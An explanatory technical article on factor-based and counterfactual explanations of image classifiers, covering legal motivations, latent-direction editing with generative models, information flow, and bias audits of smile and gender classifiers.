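# Factor-based explanation of image classifiers: which factors mattered, and would changing one have changed the decision?

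## The two questions and how latent codes let us ask them

Factor-based explanation is a family of methods for finding out why an image classifier reached a particular decision. An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to a class such as "sick leaf" or "smiling face". It outputs a numerical score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision. A factor is a property of the picture that can vary and may affect that decision, such as the number of spots on the leaf or the length of the hair around the face. To learn whether a factor matters, researchers use a generative model, a network that produces images, to make a version of the picture with that factor changed. They then run the classifier on the new version and compare the results.

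We can use the comparison to ask which factors weighed most in the decision, or whether a different value of some factor would have reversed it. These questions often have different answers, even though they sound similar.

### Two questions from the law

Both questions come from a paper on legal accountability, *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. Doshi-Velez and Kortz (2017) wrote it on behalf of a working group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. By their standard, a useful explanation of an automated decision should let an observer judge how far a given input influenced or determined the decision, and so should answer at least one of three questions.

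When most people ask for an explanation of a decision, they mean "What were the main factors?" (the main-factors question). This matters because society often prescribes which factors must count and which must not. For example, a custody decision has to take the child's interests into account, and a criminal prosecution has to leave race out. A list of the factors, ideally in order of weight, lets an outsider check whether a decision followed such rules.

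The flip question is "Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?", where a flip is a change in the decision. It tests whether the factor determined the decision, not only contributed to it. Doshi-Velez and Kortz find this question most helpful when a piece of information has both proper and improper uses, such as race in college admissions. An observer changes only that piece of information and compares the effect on the outcome with the effect expected from proper use.

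Their remaining question, "Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or vice versa?", is a check on consistency, such as whether a bank gives income more weight for one applicant than for a similar one.

In lending, the main-factors question and the flip question can have very different answers. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, compared two ways of explaining a refusal of credit. United States law requires lenders to give the principal reasons, in practice no more than four. Official guidance suggests that a lender compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or for those who just passed, then list the factors with the largest shortfall. Neither comparison measures what it would have taken for this applicant to pass. A counterfactual explanation,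 the form computer scientists have developed, gives the smallest change that would have produced a different decision, such as another $5,000 of income. Barocas and colleagues treat the principal reasons as a justification and the counterfactual as practical guidance. An applicant who receives only the counterfactual may never learn that another factor counted heavily against her in the lender's model.

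European law now allows for both questions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Automated credit assessment* (2025) on a case in which a mobile operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which personal data were used in the decision and how, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It added that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far a variation in those data would have led to a different result.

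### From pixels to latent codes

An outsider can pursue either question about a loan decision without knowing how the system works inside, by entering a different income and running the system again. An image has no such field. Its inputs are pixel values, 49,152 of them for a colour picture 128 pixels on a side, and no single value means anything to a person. Yellowing of a leaf changes thousands of these values together, and a pixel that shows leaf in one photograph can show background in the next. Doshi-Velez and Kortz saw this as the key technical challenge. They wrote that showing that a face-reading security system does not discriminate by gender would require an alternate face, similar in every way except for gender.

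Methods that work directly on pixels do not produce such a face. A heatmap marks the regions of the picture that contributed most to the score. *Explaining in Style* (2021), a Google paper, points out that heatmaps are poor at explaining properties with no particular location, such as size and colour, and that they show where a change would matter but not what the change should be. Searching directly for a small pixel change that flips the decision usually produces an adversarial example, which causes the classifier to err but which people cannot interpret.

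A generative model gives us far fewer things to change. Its generator, written G, is a network that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image G(z). Most of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator trains alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell generated images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real. In *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019) generated 128-by-128-pixel faces from codes of only 128 numbers. Nearby codes produce similar images, and moving a code in certain directions changes a recognisable property such as age or expression.

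The generator G only turns codes into images, so altering an existing photograph x requires a code that would have produced it. An encoder E is a network that finds such a code. Denton and colleagues trained theirs on generated images, whose codes z they already knew, to minimise the distance between z and E(G(z)). *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of methods for finding these codes, describes an alternative without an encoder, which searches separately for each photograph for the code whose image differs least from it. The search reproduces the photograph better but takes far longer, so hybrid methods start from the encoder's estimate and refine it.

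The last ingredient is the latent direction d, a fixed change to the code meant to alter one factor. If d lengthens hair, then G(z + d) shows the same face with longer hair, G(z + 0.5d) shows a smaller change, and G(z − d) shows shorter hair. Methods differ most in where they get their directions. Some use images that people have labelled for the factor. Others use the classifier's output or regularities in unlabelled images.

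### The common procedure

With these parts in hand, nearly every method follows the same steps:

1. Encode the image: z = E(x).
2. Change the code by a latent direction: z + d.
3. Generate two images, the reconstruction G(z) and the counterfactual image G(z + d).
4. Run the classifier f on both.
5. Compare the two scores and the two decisions.

The change in score is

f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)).

An image counts as belonging to the class when its score is at least a fixed threshold c. A flip occurs when G(z) and G(z + d) fall on opposite sides of c. Ranking directions by the change in score addresses the main-factors question, and looking for flips addresses the flip question.

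This is more than a study of correlations because the researcher sets the factor, which is called an intervention, instead of taking the values that happen to occur. Suppose the spotted leaves in a set of photographs also tend to be yellow. Spotted leaves will then get higher scores even from a classifier that responds only to yellowing. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, found a similar problem with a classifier that separates freight cars from passenger cars. Of the thousands of candidate features in a public catalogue, "trains" was the most prominent in the photographs, but it did not help explain the decision. When they altered features one by one and counted how often the decision flipped, they found that a view down a receding railway track was among the features that drove the classifier.

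Researchers have largely moved from GANs to diffusion and flow models, which build an image up from noise in many small steps. The method by Bender and colleagues is a recent example. It uses a large pretrained vision network as the encoder and takes its directions from a catalogue. The code combines the network's description of the image, which the edit changes, with a record of the noise, which the edit leaves alone and which carries much of the pose, layout and texture. The size of the step comes from the data, since each edit pushes its feature to the highest or lowest value found in a set of real images. Earlier methods often fixed the step in advance, but Bender and colleagues observe that a fixed step is too weak for some pictures and pushes others beyond anything in the data.

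A local explanation covers the classifier's decision on a single image. Two images may well have different explanations, just as payment history may explain one refused loan and low income another. A global explanation covers the classifier's behaviour over a whole collection. The same loop can produce both. Denton and colleagues average the change in score over many codes to get a global figure. For flips, the global figure is the share of images whose decision changes. If a direction raises half the scores and lowers the other half by the same amount, the changes cancel out and the average effect is zero. Averaging the absolute changes avoids this.

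### A worked example

An invented classifier makes the difference between the questions concrete. It scores leaves on three factors, each running from 0 to 1, and declares a leaf sick when the score is at least 0.5. The score is

sigmoid(2 × spots + 2 × yellowing + 0.5 × size − 1),

where the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), squeezes any number t into the range between 0 and 1. Suppose too that a perfect generator is available, so that "removing" a factor sets it to 0 and touches nothing else. Leaf A has the full value of every factor. Leaf B has no spots, slight yellowing (0.3) and full size.

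| Leaf and change | Sum inside the sigmoid | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, unchanged | 3.5 | 0.97 | sick |
| A, size removed | 3.0 | 0.95 | sick |
| A, spots removed | 1.5 | 0.82 | sick |
| A, spots and yellowing removed | −0.5 | 0.38 | healthy |
| B, unchanged | 0.1 | 0.52 | sick |
| B, size removed | −0.4 | 0.40 | healthy |
| B, yellowing removed | −0.5 | 0.38 | healthy |

Spots and yellowing are the main factors for leaf A, and they have equal weight. Removing either one alone does not change the decision, because the other is enough to keep the leaf classified as sick. The classifier labels the leaf healthy only if both are removed. Neither is therefore a necessary factor, meaning one whose removal alone would change the decision.

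Leaf B is the reverse case. Size has a quarter of the weight of the other two factors, so a global ranking would put it last. But leaf B's score is just above the threshold, and removing size lowers it by about 0.12, which is enough to reverse the decision. Removing leaf A's spots lowered its score by more, 0.15, without changing the decision. So we can't use a list of main factors to tell what would flip a decision, or conclude from a flip that a factor is generally important.

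The table also shows that the size of an effect depends on the leaf's starting score. Removing size lowers the sum by 0.5 for both leaves, but the score falls by 0.02 for leaf A and by 0.12 for leaf B, because the sigmoid is nearly flat close to 1. Partly for this reason, some papers, including *Explaining in Style*, measure effects on the sum before the sigmoid is applied. The flatness can also make one-at-a-time tests understate a factor's effect. Removing the spots from leaf A lowers its score by 0.15 if the yellowing is still there, and by 0.44 if the yellowing has already been removed.

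Removing a factor entirely is a crude change, and much current work looks for the smallest change that would flip the decision. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) ask: "what minimal change to this image would flip the model's prediction?" For leaf B, yellowing has to fall from 0.3 to just under 0.25, or size from 1 to just under 0.8. The change in yellowing looks smaller, but only if a step of 0.05 counts the same for yellowing as for size. Barocas and colleagues raise the same difficulty about income and length of employment, which have no natural common scale. The smallest change can also be harder to understand. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) consider a face already on the border between "smiling" and "serious". A faint mix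 of unrelated pixel changes would flip the classification, but a pronounced change to the mouth alone tells the viewer more.

### When the answer is valid

We assumed a perfect generator in the leaf example. With a real one, the procedure gives a reliable answer only if the reconstruction is faithful, the altered image is realistic, and nothing but the intended factor has changed.

A reconstruction is faithful if G(E(x)) looks like x to people and the classifier scores the two alike. Encoders do lose detail, and Xia and colleagues note that they sometimes fail to preserve a person's identity. Even a small loss can change the decision when the score is near the threshold. If the encoder recorded leaf B's yellowing as 0.2 instead of 0.3, the reconstruction would score 0.48 and count as healthy before any edit. Comparing the original photograph with the altered image would then wrongly attribute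 the changed decision to the edit. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) therefore compares the altered image with the reconstruction, since both come from the same code and the encoder's error doesn't contribute to the difference between them. The reconstruction may still be a poor substitute for the photograph, and where the classifier gives the two different decisions, the comparison explains the decision about the reconstruction, not the one about the photograph.

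Realism matters because a classifier's response to an impossible image reveals little about its response to real ones. O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, compare such a result to telling a loan applicant that a negative number of late payments would have secured the loan. In their account, a factor helps explain a classifier if changing it while holding the others fixed changes the output, provided the new combination occurs naturally in the data. But even a plausible image can flip a decision by landing on a local irregularity of the classifier that is unrelated to its wider behavior, as Bender and colleagues (2025) warn. They would accept a lower-quality image if it correctly showed which feature the classifier uses.

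The requirement that only the intended factor change is often the hardest to meet. When a direction produces a large change in score, Denton and colleagues note that the classifier may be responding to the factor or to some other difference between the two images. For example, a direction meant to remove leaf A's spots might also remove its yellowing, a problem called entanglement. The score would fall to 0.38, and the flip would be attributed to the spots alone, even though removing only the spots could not have caused it. For some purposes, holding everything else fixed is the wrong aim. Barocas and colleagues observe that a person who waits for a raise increases her length of employment along with her income.

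Researchers have turned these demands into measurements. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, took three properties that counterfactuals have in any causal model and derived a test from each:

- Composition: set a factor to the value it already has, and the image should come back unchanged. Repeating the operation many times brings out damage too slight to notice after one pass.
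- Effectiveness: set a factor to a new value, and the new image should show that value. A separate program usually has to read the value off, and it makes errors of its own or relies on something that merely accompanies the factor.
- Reversibility: change a factor and change it back, and the original image should return.

Composition measures how faithfully a model reconstructs the original image, and effectiveness measures whether an edit had its intended effect. These tests are still used, for example in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025), but no single score is enough to judge a model. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) gives the extreme case of a model that ignores every requested edit and returns the original image. Such a model is useless but still scores perfectly on composition and reversibility.

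Real models face a milder form of the same conflict. *Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (2021) found that a code is easier to edit well if it reproduces the photograph slightly less exactly. Some diffusion methods ease the conflict by improving reconstruction. For example, the 2026 method of Bender and colleagues stores the noise from every step and replays it, so an unedited code returns its input exactly. They also encode each altered image again and count a flip only if the intended feature has moved in the requested direction. This check catches edits that don't show up in the image, but not edits that change other features along with the intended one.

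## Handwritten digits: learning factors from the classifier's own output

A latent direction learned from labelled pictures can only describe a factor that someone has labelled. In 2020, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues published a method that needs no labels. It trains a new generator for the classifier under study and uses the classifier's output to sort the latent code into factors that affect the decision and factors that do not. They tested it mainly on MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The difference between a 3 and an 8 is easy to see, so readers can judge whether the method found it.

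### Splitting the latent code

The latent code has two parts. The K numbers in α (alpha) should affect the classifier's output. The L numbers in β (beta) should describe everything else that varies in the images, such as the slant of the handwriting. The generator G turns both into an image X, and the classifier assigns X a probability for each class Y.

In the causal graph that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume, arrows run from α and β to the image X, and from X to Y. Y is the classifier's output, not the correct label, so if the classifier mistakes a sloppy 3 for an 8, the explanation has to account for the 8. α and β have the same position in the graph. They differ because G is trained so that changing β alters the image only in ways that don't affect the classifier's output.

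No arrow joins α to β or leads into either. During training, each number in the code is a separate draw from a standard normal distribution, so the factors are independent. Much of the argument that follows depends on this independence.

The method needs each class's probability and its gradient, the rate at which that probability changes as the pixels change. It therefore suits someone who has a copy of the classifier. Someone who can only submit pictures and see the decisions could not use it.

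### Information flow

Training such a generator requires a measure of how strongly α influences Y. A common choice is the average causal effect, the difference in mean output between two settings of a factor, but it can miss strong influences. Suppose a classifier assigns a class probability 0.9 when a digit leans far to the left or far to the right, and 0.1 when it is upright. The mean output is the same at both extremes, so comparing them gives an effect of zero.

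O'Shaughnessy and colleagues chose information flow instead, a measure that Nihat Ay and Daniel Polani defined in 2008:

I(α → Y) = average over α of Σ_y p(y | do(α)) × log₂[p(y | do(α)) / p̄(y)].

The term p(y | do(α)) is the probability of class y when someone sets the factor to α and lets β vary as usual. The "do" marks an intervention. The term p̄(y) is the average of that probability over all values of α. If changing α does not affect the probability, the two terms are equal, the logarithm is zero and no information flows.

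Take a factor with two equally likely values, one of which sets the probability of "8" to 0.9 and the other to 0.1. The average p̄ is then 0.5, and each value contributes

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53.

The factor carries about 0.53 bits. It would carry one bit if it determined the class, and none if both of its values gave a class probability of 0.5. In the leaning-digit example, the information flow is also 0.53 bits if half the digits are upright and a quarter lean each way, so information flow detects the influence that the average causal effect missed.

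Information flow is usually hard to compute from data, because data show which values occurred, not what would happen if someone set them. Mutual information is easier to compute. Its formula is the same except that p(y | do(α)) is replaced by p(y | α), the share of class y among images that happen to have the value α. The two measures can differ greatly. In the earlier example of a classifier that responds only to yellowing, spots and decisions have positive mutual information because spotted leaves tend to be yellow, but the information flow from spots is zero.

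That cannot happen in the graph for α and β. Nothing influences α, and α is independent of β, so images that happen to have a given α contain the same mix of β as images in which someone has set α to that value. Hence p(y | do(α)) = p(y | α), and information flow equals mutual information, written I(α; Y). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add that mutual information generally measures correlation, and that the causal reading depends on their modelling choices.

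### The objective and its settings

Training looks for the generator that maximises

I(α; Y) + λ × D,

where D measures how closely the generated images match the real data and λ (lambda) sets the weight of that match. With no D in the sum, the generator could achieve a large influence through images that look like no digit at all.

The generator is half of a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that trains an encoder and a generator together. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, so that a random code also gives a plausible image. For D, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used the VAE's usual training score, a lower bound on the probability that the model assigns to the real images.

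They re-estimated the influence at every training step. For the 3s and 8s, they drew 100 values of α, combined each with 25 draws of β, and ran the classifier on the 2,500 resulting images. They kept the classifier fixed and used its gradient to adjust the generator so that α would have more effect.

Somebody still has to choose K, L and λ. The paper gives a procedure:

1. Start with no α factors and train for fidelity alone. Add β factors until D stops improving, which fixes the total number of factors.
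2. Turn one β factor into an α factor, then raise λ until D is close to its value from step 1.
3. Repeat step 2 until a further α factor adds no more influence, and keep the settings from just before that point.

The resulting explanation is short because a factor enters α only if it adds influence. Raising λ each time keeps that added influence from making the images less realistic.

The generator also has to be large enough, because a useful explanation needs good images as well as a clean split between α and β. The researchers varied the number of filters, the small pattern detectors in each layer of the network. With 8 filters per layer, changing α changed the classifier's output and changing β did not, but the generated clothes looked little like those in the training data. With 64 filters, both the split and the images were good.

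### Two classifiers with known answers

Before turning to images, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the objective in cases simple enough to solve. The data come from a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction. The generator is linear, so each factor moves a point along a fixed direction w.

A linear classifier divides the space with a straight boundary. Its output is σ(a·x), where σ is an S-shaped curve and the vector a, called the normal, is perpendicular to the boundary. Moving a point along a changes the output fastest, while moving it parallel to the boundary does not change the output. A good explanation should therefore be one factor that points along a. The paper proves that for one α factor and any λ above zero, the objective is largest when w_α points along a and all the β directions are perpendicular to a.

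The proof starts from symmetry. The cloud extends equally to both sides of the boundary, so the classes are equally likely overall whichever directions the generator uses, and the uncertainty about Y is always one bit to begin with. All that matters is how much uncertainty remains once α is known. With the cumulative normal curve as σ, the probability of class 1 for a given α is

p(Y = 1 | α) = σ(α × (a·w_α) / √(1 + s)),

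where s is the variance that β and random noise produce along a. A large a·w_α moves this probability towards 0 or 1 and so removes uncertainty. A large s moves it back towards one half. For directions of fixed length, a·w_α is largest when w_α lies along a, and s is smallest when the β directions are perpendicular to a. Fidelity to a round cloud also favours perpendicular directions, so here the two terms of the objective do not conflict.

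Influence and fidelity do conflict for the "and" classifier, whose output is σ(a₁·x) × σ(a₂·x), with a₁ and a₂ at right angles. The output is high only in the quarter of the plane where a₁·x and a₂·x are both positive, and it varies most along the diagonal between a₁ and a₂. With two α factors and no β, the influence term is largest when both factors point along that diagonal. But the factors are then identical, so the generated points bunch around a line instead of filling the data cloud. Fidelity is best when the factors are at right angles. With a small λ, both factors stay near the diagonal, and as λ grows they turn away from it in opposite directions.

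The factors a user sees depend on λ as well as on the classifier. With a low λ, the user would see two nearly identical factors and might conclude that the classifier uses one property when it uses two. The procedure for choosing λ reduces this risk by keeping D near the best value the model reached without any α factors.

### Digits and clothes

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell 3s from 8s, which it did with 99.6% accuracy on new images. Their procedure selected one α factor, seven β factors and a λ of 0.05. They then encoded real digits and varied one factor at a time. Varying α changed the strokes that distinguish 3s from 8s, turning one digit into the other and changing the classifier's output, while slant and thickness stayed the same. The β factors changed slant, thickness and other aspects of style without affecting the output.

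The same paper compares these pictures with heatmaps from four established methods. The loops, thickness and rotation of an 8 all involve the same pixels, so a heatmap that highlights those pixels cannot show which property mattered, while the learned factors separate them. This comparison relies on visual judgment of two images, the first 3 and the first 8 in the validation set. Another classifier, for 1s, 4s and 9s, needed two α and two β factors, with λ at 0.1. In its images, the left branch of a 4 gradually closes into the loop of a 9 while the stem stays in place.

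The quantitative tests used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images in the same format as MNIST. The classifier sorted T-shirts, dresses and coats with 95.2% accuracy, and the procedure selected two α factors, four β factors and again a λ of 0.05. The first test measured the information flow from each factor separately, which was large for the α factors and small for the β factors. The large α values mostly confirm that training worked, since it maximised the influence of α. The small β values are more informative, because no term in the objective directly penalises influence through β.

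In the factor-removal test, the researchers encoded real images, replaced one factor in each code with a random value, generated new images and ran the classifier on them. Accuracy dropped markedly when they replaced an α factor and barely changed when they replaced a β factor. Pixel-based methods similarly blank out parts of the picture, but this produces images unlike any in the data, a problem that replacing a factor mostly avoids. The test also comes closer to showing whether changing a factor would change the decision, since accuracy can fall only if some decisions change. But the replacements are random, and the drop in accuracy is a net figure because decisions that change from wrong to right offset some that change from right to wrong.

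The influence score also limits how much of the classifier's behaviour α can have missed. With three classes, mutual information can be at most log(3), or about 1.10 nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The clothing explanation reached 1.03 nats. Knowing α therefore leaves at most 0.10 bits of uncertainty about the class, and the best guess from α is wrong at most 5% of the time. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the α factors explain at least 95% of the classifier's behaviour. This figure applies to images from the generator, so it doesn't account for how the classifier responds to features of real clothes that the generator fails to reproduce.

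The choice of images matters for the same reason. The explainer can train on any collection of images, not only the classifier's training data, but it finds only the factors that vary in that collection. If nobody in the collection wears glasses, the explainer will never identify glasses as a factor that matters.

### Factors from the image, from groups and from inside the network

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) had already used mutual information to give latent codes a meaning. An ordinary GAN may tangle its input so thoroughly that no single number in it corresponds to anything a person would recognise. *InfoGAN* therefore divides the input into random noise z and a few structured numbers c, and rewards the generator for a high I(c; G(z, c)), the information that the image carries about c. An extra network is trained to recover c from the image. The more accurately it does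 so, the more information about c the image must contain.

On MNIST, Chen and colleagues gave the generator one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes. After training without labels, changing the ten-valued code usually changed which digit the generator drew. When they matched each value of this code to a digit, it classified digits with an error rate of 5%. The continuous codes came to control the digits' slant and width.

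*InfoGAN* trains without the classifier being explained, so its codes are tied to the image, whereas the 2020 method ties α to the classifier's decision. Slant makes a good *InfoGAN* code because it is easy to see, but for a classifier of 3s and 8s it belongs in β. A faint detail that affects the classifier's decision may never get its own code. The slant code is also entangled with other features, because the generator adjusts thickness and stroke style to keep the digit natural as the slant changes. Chen and colleagues found this remarkable, and it helps in making images, but it is a fault in an explanation because a change in the classifier's score could come from the thickness rather than the slant.

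*SAGE* (2026) uses group labels to learn, on top of a pretrained image encoder, the factors that distinguish a target group of images from a background group. From these labels alone, it recovered digits, types of eyewear and retinal diseases. *LeapFactual* (2025) similarly separates class-related from residual information. However, a given classifier may not use the factors that distinguish two groups of images. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues note that methods of this kind could explain a classifier if its decisions defined the groups. This would discard the finer information in the classifier's probabilities, which their own method keeps.

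Another way to find factors is to look inside the network. Between pixels and scores, a classifier computes long lists of numbers called its hidden representation. Meaning is spread across these numbers, so no single one stands for colour or shape. Esser, Rombach and Ommer (2020), in *A Disentangling Invertible Interpretation Network for Explaining Latent Representations*, trained a second network, T, to translate the hidden representation into separate factors. T is invertible, which means every set of factors translates back into exactly one hidden representation and no information is lost in either direction.

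T learns each factor from pairs of images that share it. For "digit", both images show the same digit, perhaps in different colours. Training makes the numbers for the shared factor correlate strongly between the two images (0.9) and makes all the other numbers unrelated. A residual factor captures whatever the pairs do not cover. Where suitable pairs are scarce, a user can supply two sketches, one with round shapes and one with angular shapes, and a style-transfer program redraws the training images in both styles.

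Esser and colleagues tested this on a classifier of randomly coloured MNIST digits with an accuracy of about 97%. They translated its hidden representation just before the final layer into factors, then varied one factor at random near its starting value while keeping the others fixed. They translated each result back and ran the classifier's last layer on it. Varying the digit factor changed the predicted class, while varying the colour factor had little effect. The sizes of the factors are consistent with this result, since 22 of the 64 hidden dimensions were assigned to the digit and 11 to colour. In an autoencoder, which has to reproduce the colours, the digit received 12 and colour 19.

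The test was repeated with ResNet-50, a much larger network trained to recognise animals by their faces. Raising or lowering the greyscale factor did not change its predictions, but changing the roundness of the contours often did.

Unlike the 2020 method of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, the invertible network does not require rebuilding images, so reconstruction error cannot distort the classifier's response. It can also show an auditor directly that a classifier ignores a named factor. However, the user needs access to the network's interior, and testing a chosen factor requires image pairs that define it. Without such pairs, T can still separate the representation into independent factors, but the user has to work out what each one means. A classifier also has no generator attached, so the user cannot view the altered representation as an image, and it may not correspond to any possible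 image.

Factors can also remain entangled when the model is invertible. Esser and colleagues found a beard direction in a face autoencoder by averaging the difference between faces with and without beards. Moving along this direction also changed the apparent gender in three of the four examples they show, because beards and gender are correlated in the data.

### From an average to a single decision

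Information flow addresses the question of which factors mattered by measuring the influence of each factor, or of all of α together, across the whole range of generated images. As in the leaf example, a high rank does not mean that changing the factor is likely to flip the decision. Three invented factors illustrate this. Each has two equally likely values and the same effect on every image, and the classifier decides for the class when it gives the class a probability of at least 0.5.

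| Class probability at the two values | Information flow | Effect of switching values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.53 bits | decision flips |
| 0.99 and 0.6 | 0.21 bits | decision stays the same |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.03 bits | decision flips |

The formula uses the classifier's probabilities but not its decision threshold, so a factor can carry a lot of information without affecting the decision. The factor that moves the probability between 0.99 and 0.6 carries seven times as much information as the one that moves it between 0.6 and 0.4, but only the second flips the decision.

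Averaging over β can also hide an influence completely. Suppose a thicker stroke raises the probability of "8" from 0.1 to 0.9 in upright digits and lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 in slanted ones, and half the digits are slanted. Averaged over slant, the probability is 0.5 for both thick and thin strokes, so thickness alone carries no information. The same is true of slant alone, but together they carry 0.53 bits. This is one reason O'Shaughnessy and colleagues measure all the α factors jointly instead of adding up their separate scores. It also means a ranking of single factors, like the one for the clothes classifier, can place an important factor last.

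Measuring the influence of α while holding β fixed, written I(α; Y | β), would reveal the effect of thickness. The researchers analysed this version but preferred the simpler one. The conditional version raises α's score when α and β become related among images of the same class, and the researchers saw no strong reason to expect that pattern in factors they had trained to be independent.

For a single image, a user can encode it, move α and see where the decision changes. The digit pictures show 3s becoming 8s this way. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also suggest searching the code for the smallest change that flips a decision, which should be far easier than searching among pixels, but they left this for later work.

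*Explainable AI in Time-Sensitive Scenarios* (2025) improves on ABELE, an earlier method for this sort of local problem. ABELE encodes one image and generates many similar codes. A discriminator discards unsuitable codes, a decoder turns the rest into images, and the classifier labels them. ABELE then trains a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the code, to imitate the classifier in that neighbourhood. The branch that the original image follows gives a rule for its decision, and a nearby branch that ends in a different decision suggests a change that could flip it. The method needs only the classifier's labels, not its gradients. Because the tree only approximates the classifier, confirming the flip requires running the classifier on the altered image.

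### The assumption of independence

The causal interpretation of I(α; Y) depends on the graph, especially on the independence of the factors. Generated images meet this condition because whoever generates them draws each factor separately. In real images, some factors cause others, as age causes grey hair, and the graph has no arrows between factors. Even if the learned factors are independent, they may not be the ones that produced the images, and people may not be able to name them. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues mention dependent factors as future work. They also warn that explanations built from neural networks, which are themselves hard to understand, can give false assurance that a system is fair.

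Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, applies the same definition of information flow to image patches instead of latent factors, although independence is harder to defend for patches. For each image, a selector network picks the few patches with the most influence on the output, given all the other patches. On 3s and 8s, when the classifier was shown only four of the 49 patches, its decision matched the one it made on the full image 95.1% of the time, compared with 94.0% for an older method that uses plain mutual information. On colour photographs of birds and trucks, with a fifth of the pixels shown, agreement was only 61%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

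Tan's proof that information flow equals conditional mutual information uses the 2020 graph, in which the two sets of variables are independent. Neighbouring patches of a pen stroke are not independent, so the causal label is less well supported here than for separately drawn latent factors. Blanking the remaining patches also produces the unnatural images that a generator was meant to avoid, but the method explains each image separately and needs no generator. Its accuracy test measures whether the chosen patches are sufficient to reproduce the decision, not whether changing them would flip it.

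Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CauFinder*, drop the assumption that the two parts of the code are independent. Their data are measurements of gene activity, and a VAE splits its code into a causal part z_c and a spurious part z_s. Both parts derive from the same measurements x, so they can be correlated, and plain mutual information would credit z_c with effects that belong to z_s. To correct for this, they compute

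P(y | do(z_c)) = Σ_x P(y | z_c, x) × P(x),

which averages over the measured profiles while z_c stays fixed. The correction works only if the measurements capture everything that influences both the code and the outcome.

*CauFinder* learns to predict the state of a cell, such as resistance to a drug, and does not explain an existing classifier. Its causal claims are therefore about cells, and rerunning a network cannot confirm them. Zhang and colleagues tested one of them in the laboratory, that the gene DAAM1 drives resistance to the lung cancer drug osimertinib. When they suppressed the gene in lung cancer cells, a lower dose of the drug produced the same effect.

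## Smile and gender classifiers: changing one labelled facial attribute

The factors that O'Shaughnessy and colleagues learned from a digit classifier had no names, so someone had to look at the pictures to work out what each one changed. An auditor often starts instead with a named factor that ought not to matter, such as hair length for a smile detector. If people have already labelled a set of photographs for hair length, the auditor can learn a latent direction from those labels and test the factor directly. Researchers usually call a labelled factor an attribute.

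In 2019, Denton and colleagues tested a smile detector by trying to change one labelled facial attribute at a time. Editing several of these attributes changed the detector's output, but editing one often changed others too. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues designed an experiment on gender classifiers to address this problem. Their results challenged a well-known finding about why such classifiers make more mistakes on dark-skinned women.

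### A latent direction from labels

Denton and colleagues used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that annotators have marked for the presence or absence of 40 attributes, such as heavy makeup, a beard or blond hair. On these photographs they trained both their generator and a neural network to detect smiles, which reached an accuracy of 89.3%.

They obtained the direction for an attribute such as heavy makeup as follows:

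1. Encode 800 photographs that have the label and 800 that do not.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of codes. It computes w·z + b for each code z and assigns z to the makeup group if the result is above zero. The codes for which the result is exactly zero form a flat boundary through the latent space.
3. Take the vector w, which is perpendicular to the boundary, and scale it to length 1. This is the latent direction d.

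A step along d raises w·z + b more than any other step of the same length, so the face G(z + t × d) gains makeup as t rises from 0 to 1 and loses it as t falls from 0 to −1. Although the labels record only whether makeup is present, moving along d changes the amount of makeup continuously.

The smile detector is not used to find the direction d, so d should describe makeup whether or not the detector responds to it. But the linear classifier will use anything that separates the two groups. If the faces with makeup smile more often, d will add a smile along with the makeup, and the detector will be right to respond. Denton and colleagues therefore chose groups with equal shares of smiling faces. They also balanced the groups by CelebA's "Male" label, because many other attributes are strongly correlated with it.

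They chose not to make a direction for "Male". The label treats gender as binary and as visible in a photograph, and a direction learned from it would change a set of stereotyped features at once. They recommend editing only features that an observer can see, such as hair or a beard.

### Measuring changes in score and in decision

Denton and colleagues defined two measures. Score sensitivity is the familiar change in score, f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z)), averaged over many codes z. For classification sensitivity, they replaced the score with the decision y, which is 1 ("smiling") if the score is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise:

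average over z of [y(G(z + d)) − y(G(z))].

Each term in the second average is 1 if the edit changes the decision from "not smiling" to "smiling", −1 if it does the reverse, and 0 if the decision stays the same. The average is the share of faces whose decision changes to "smiling" minus the share whose decision changes to "not smiling", so changes in opposite directions cancel.

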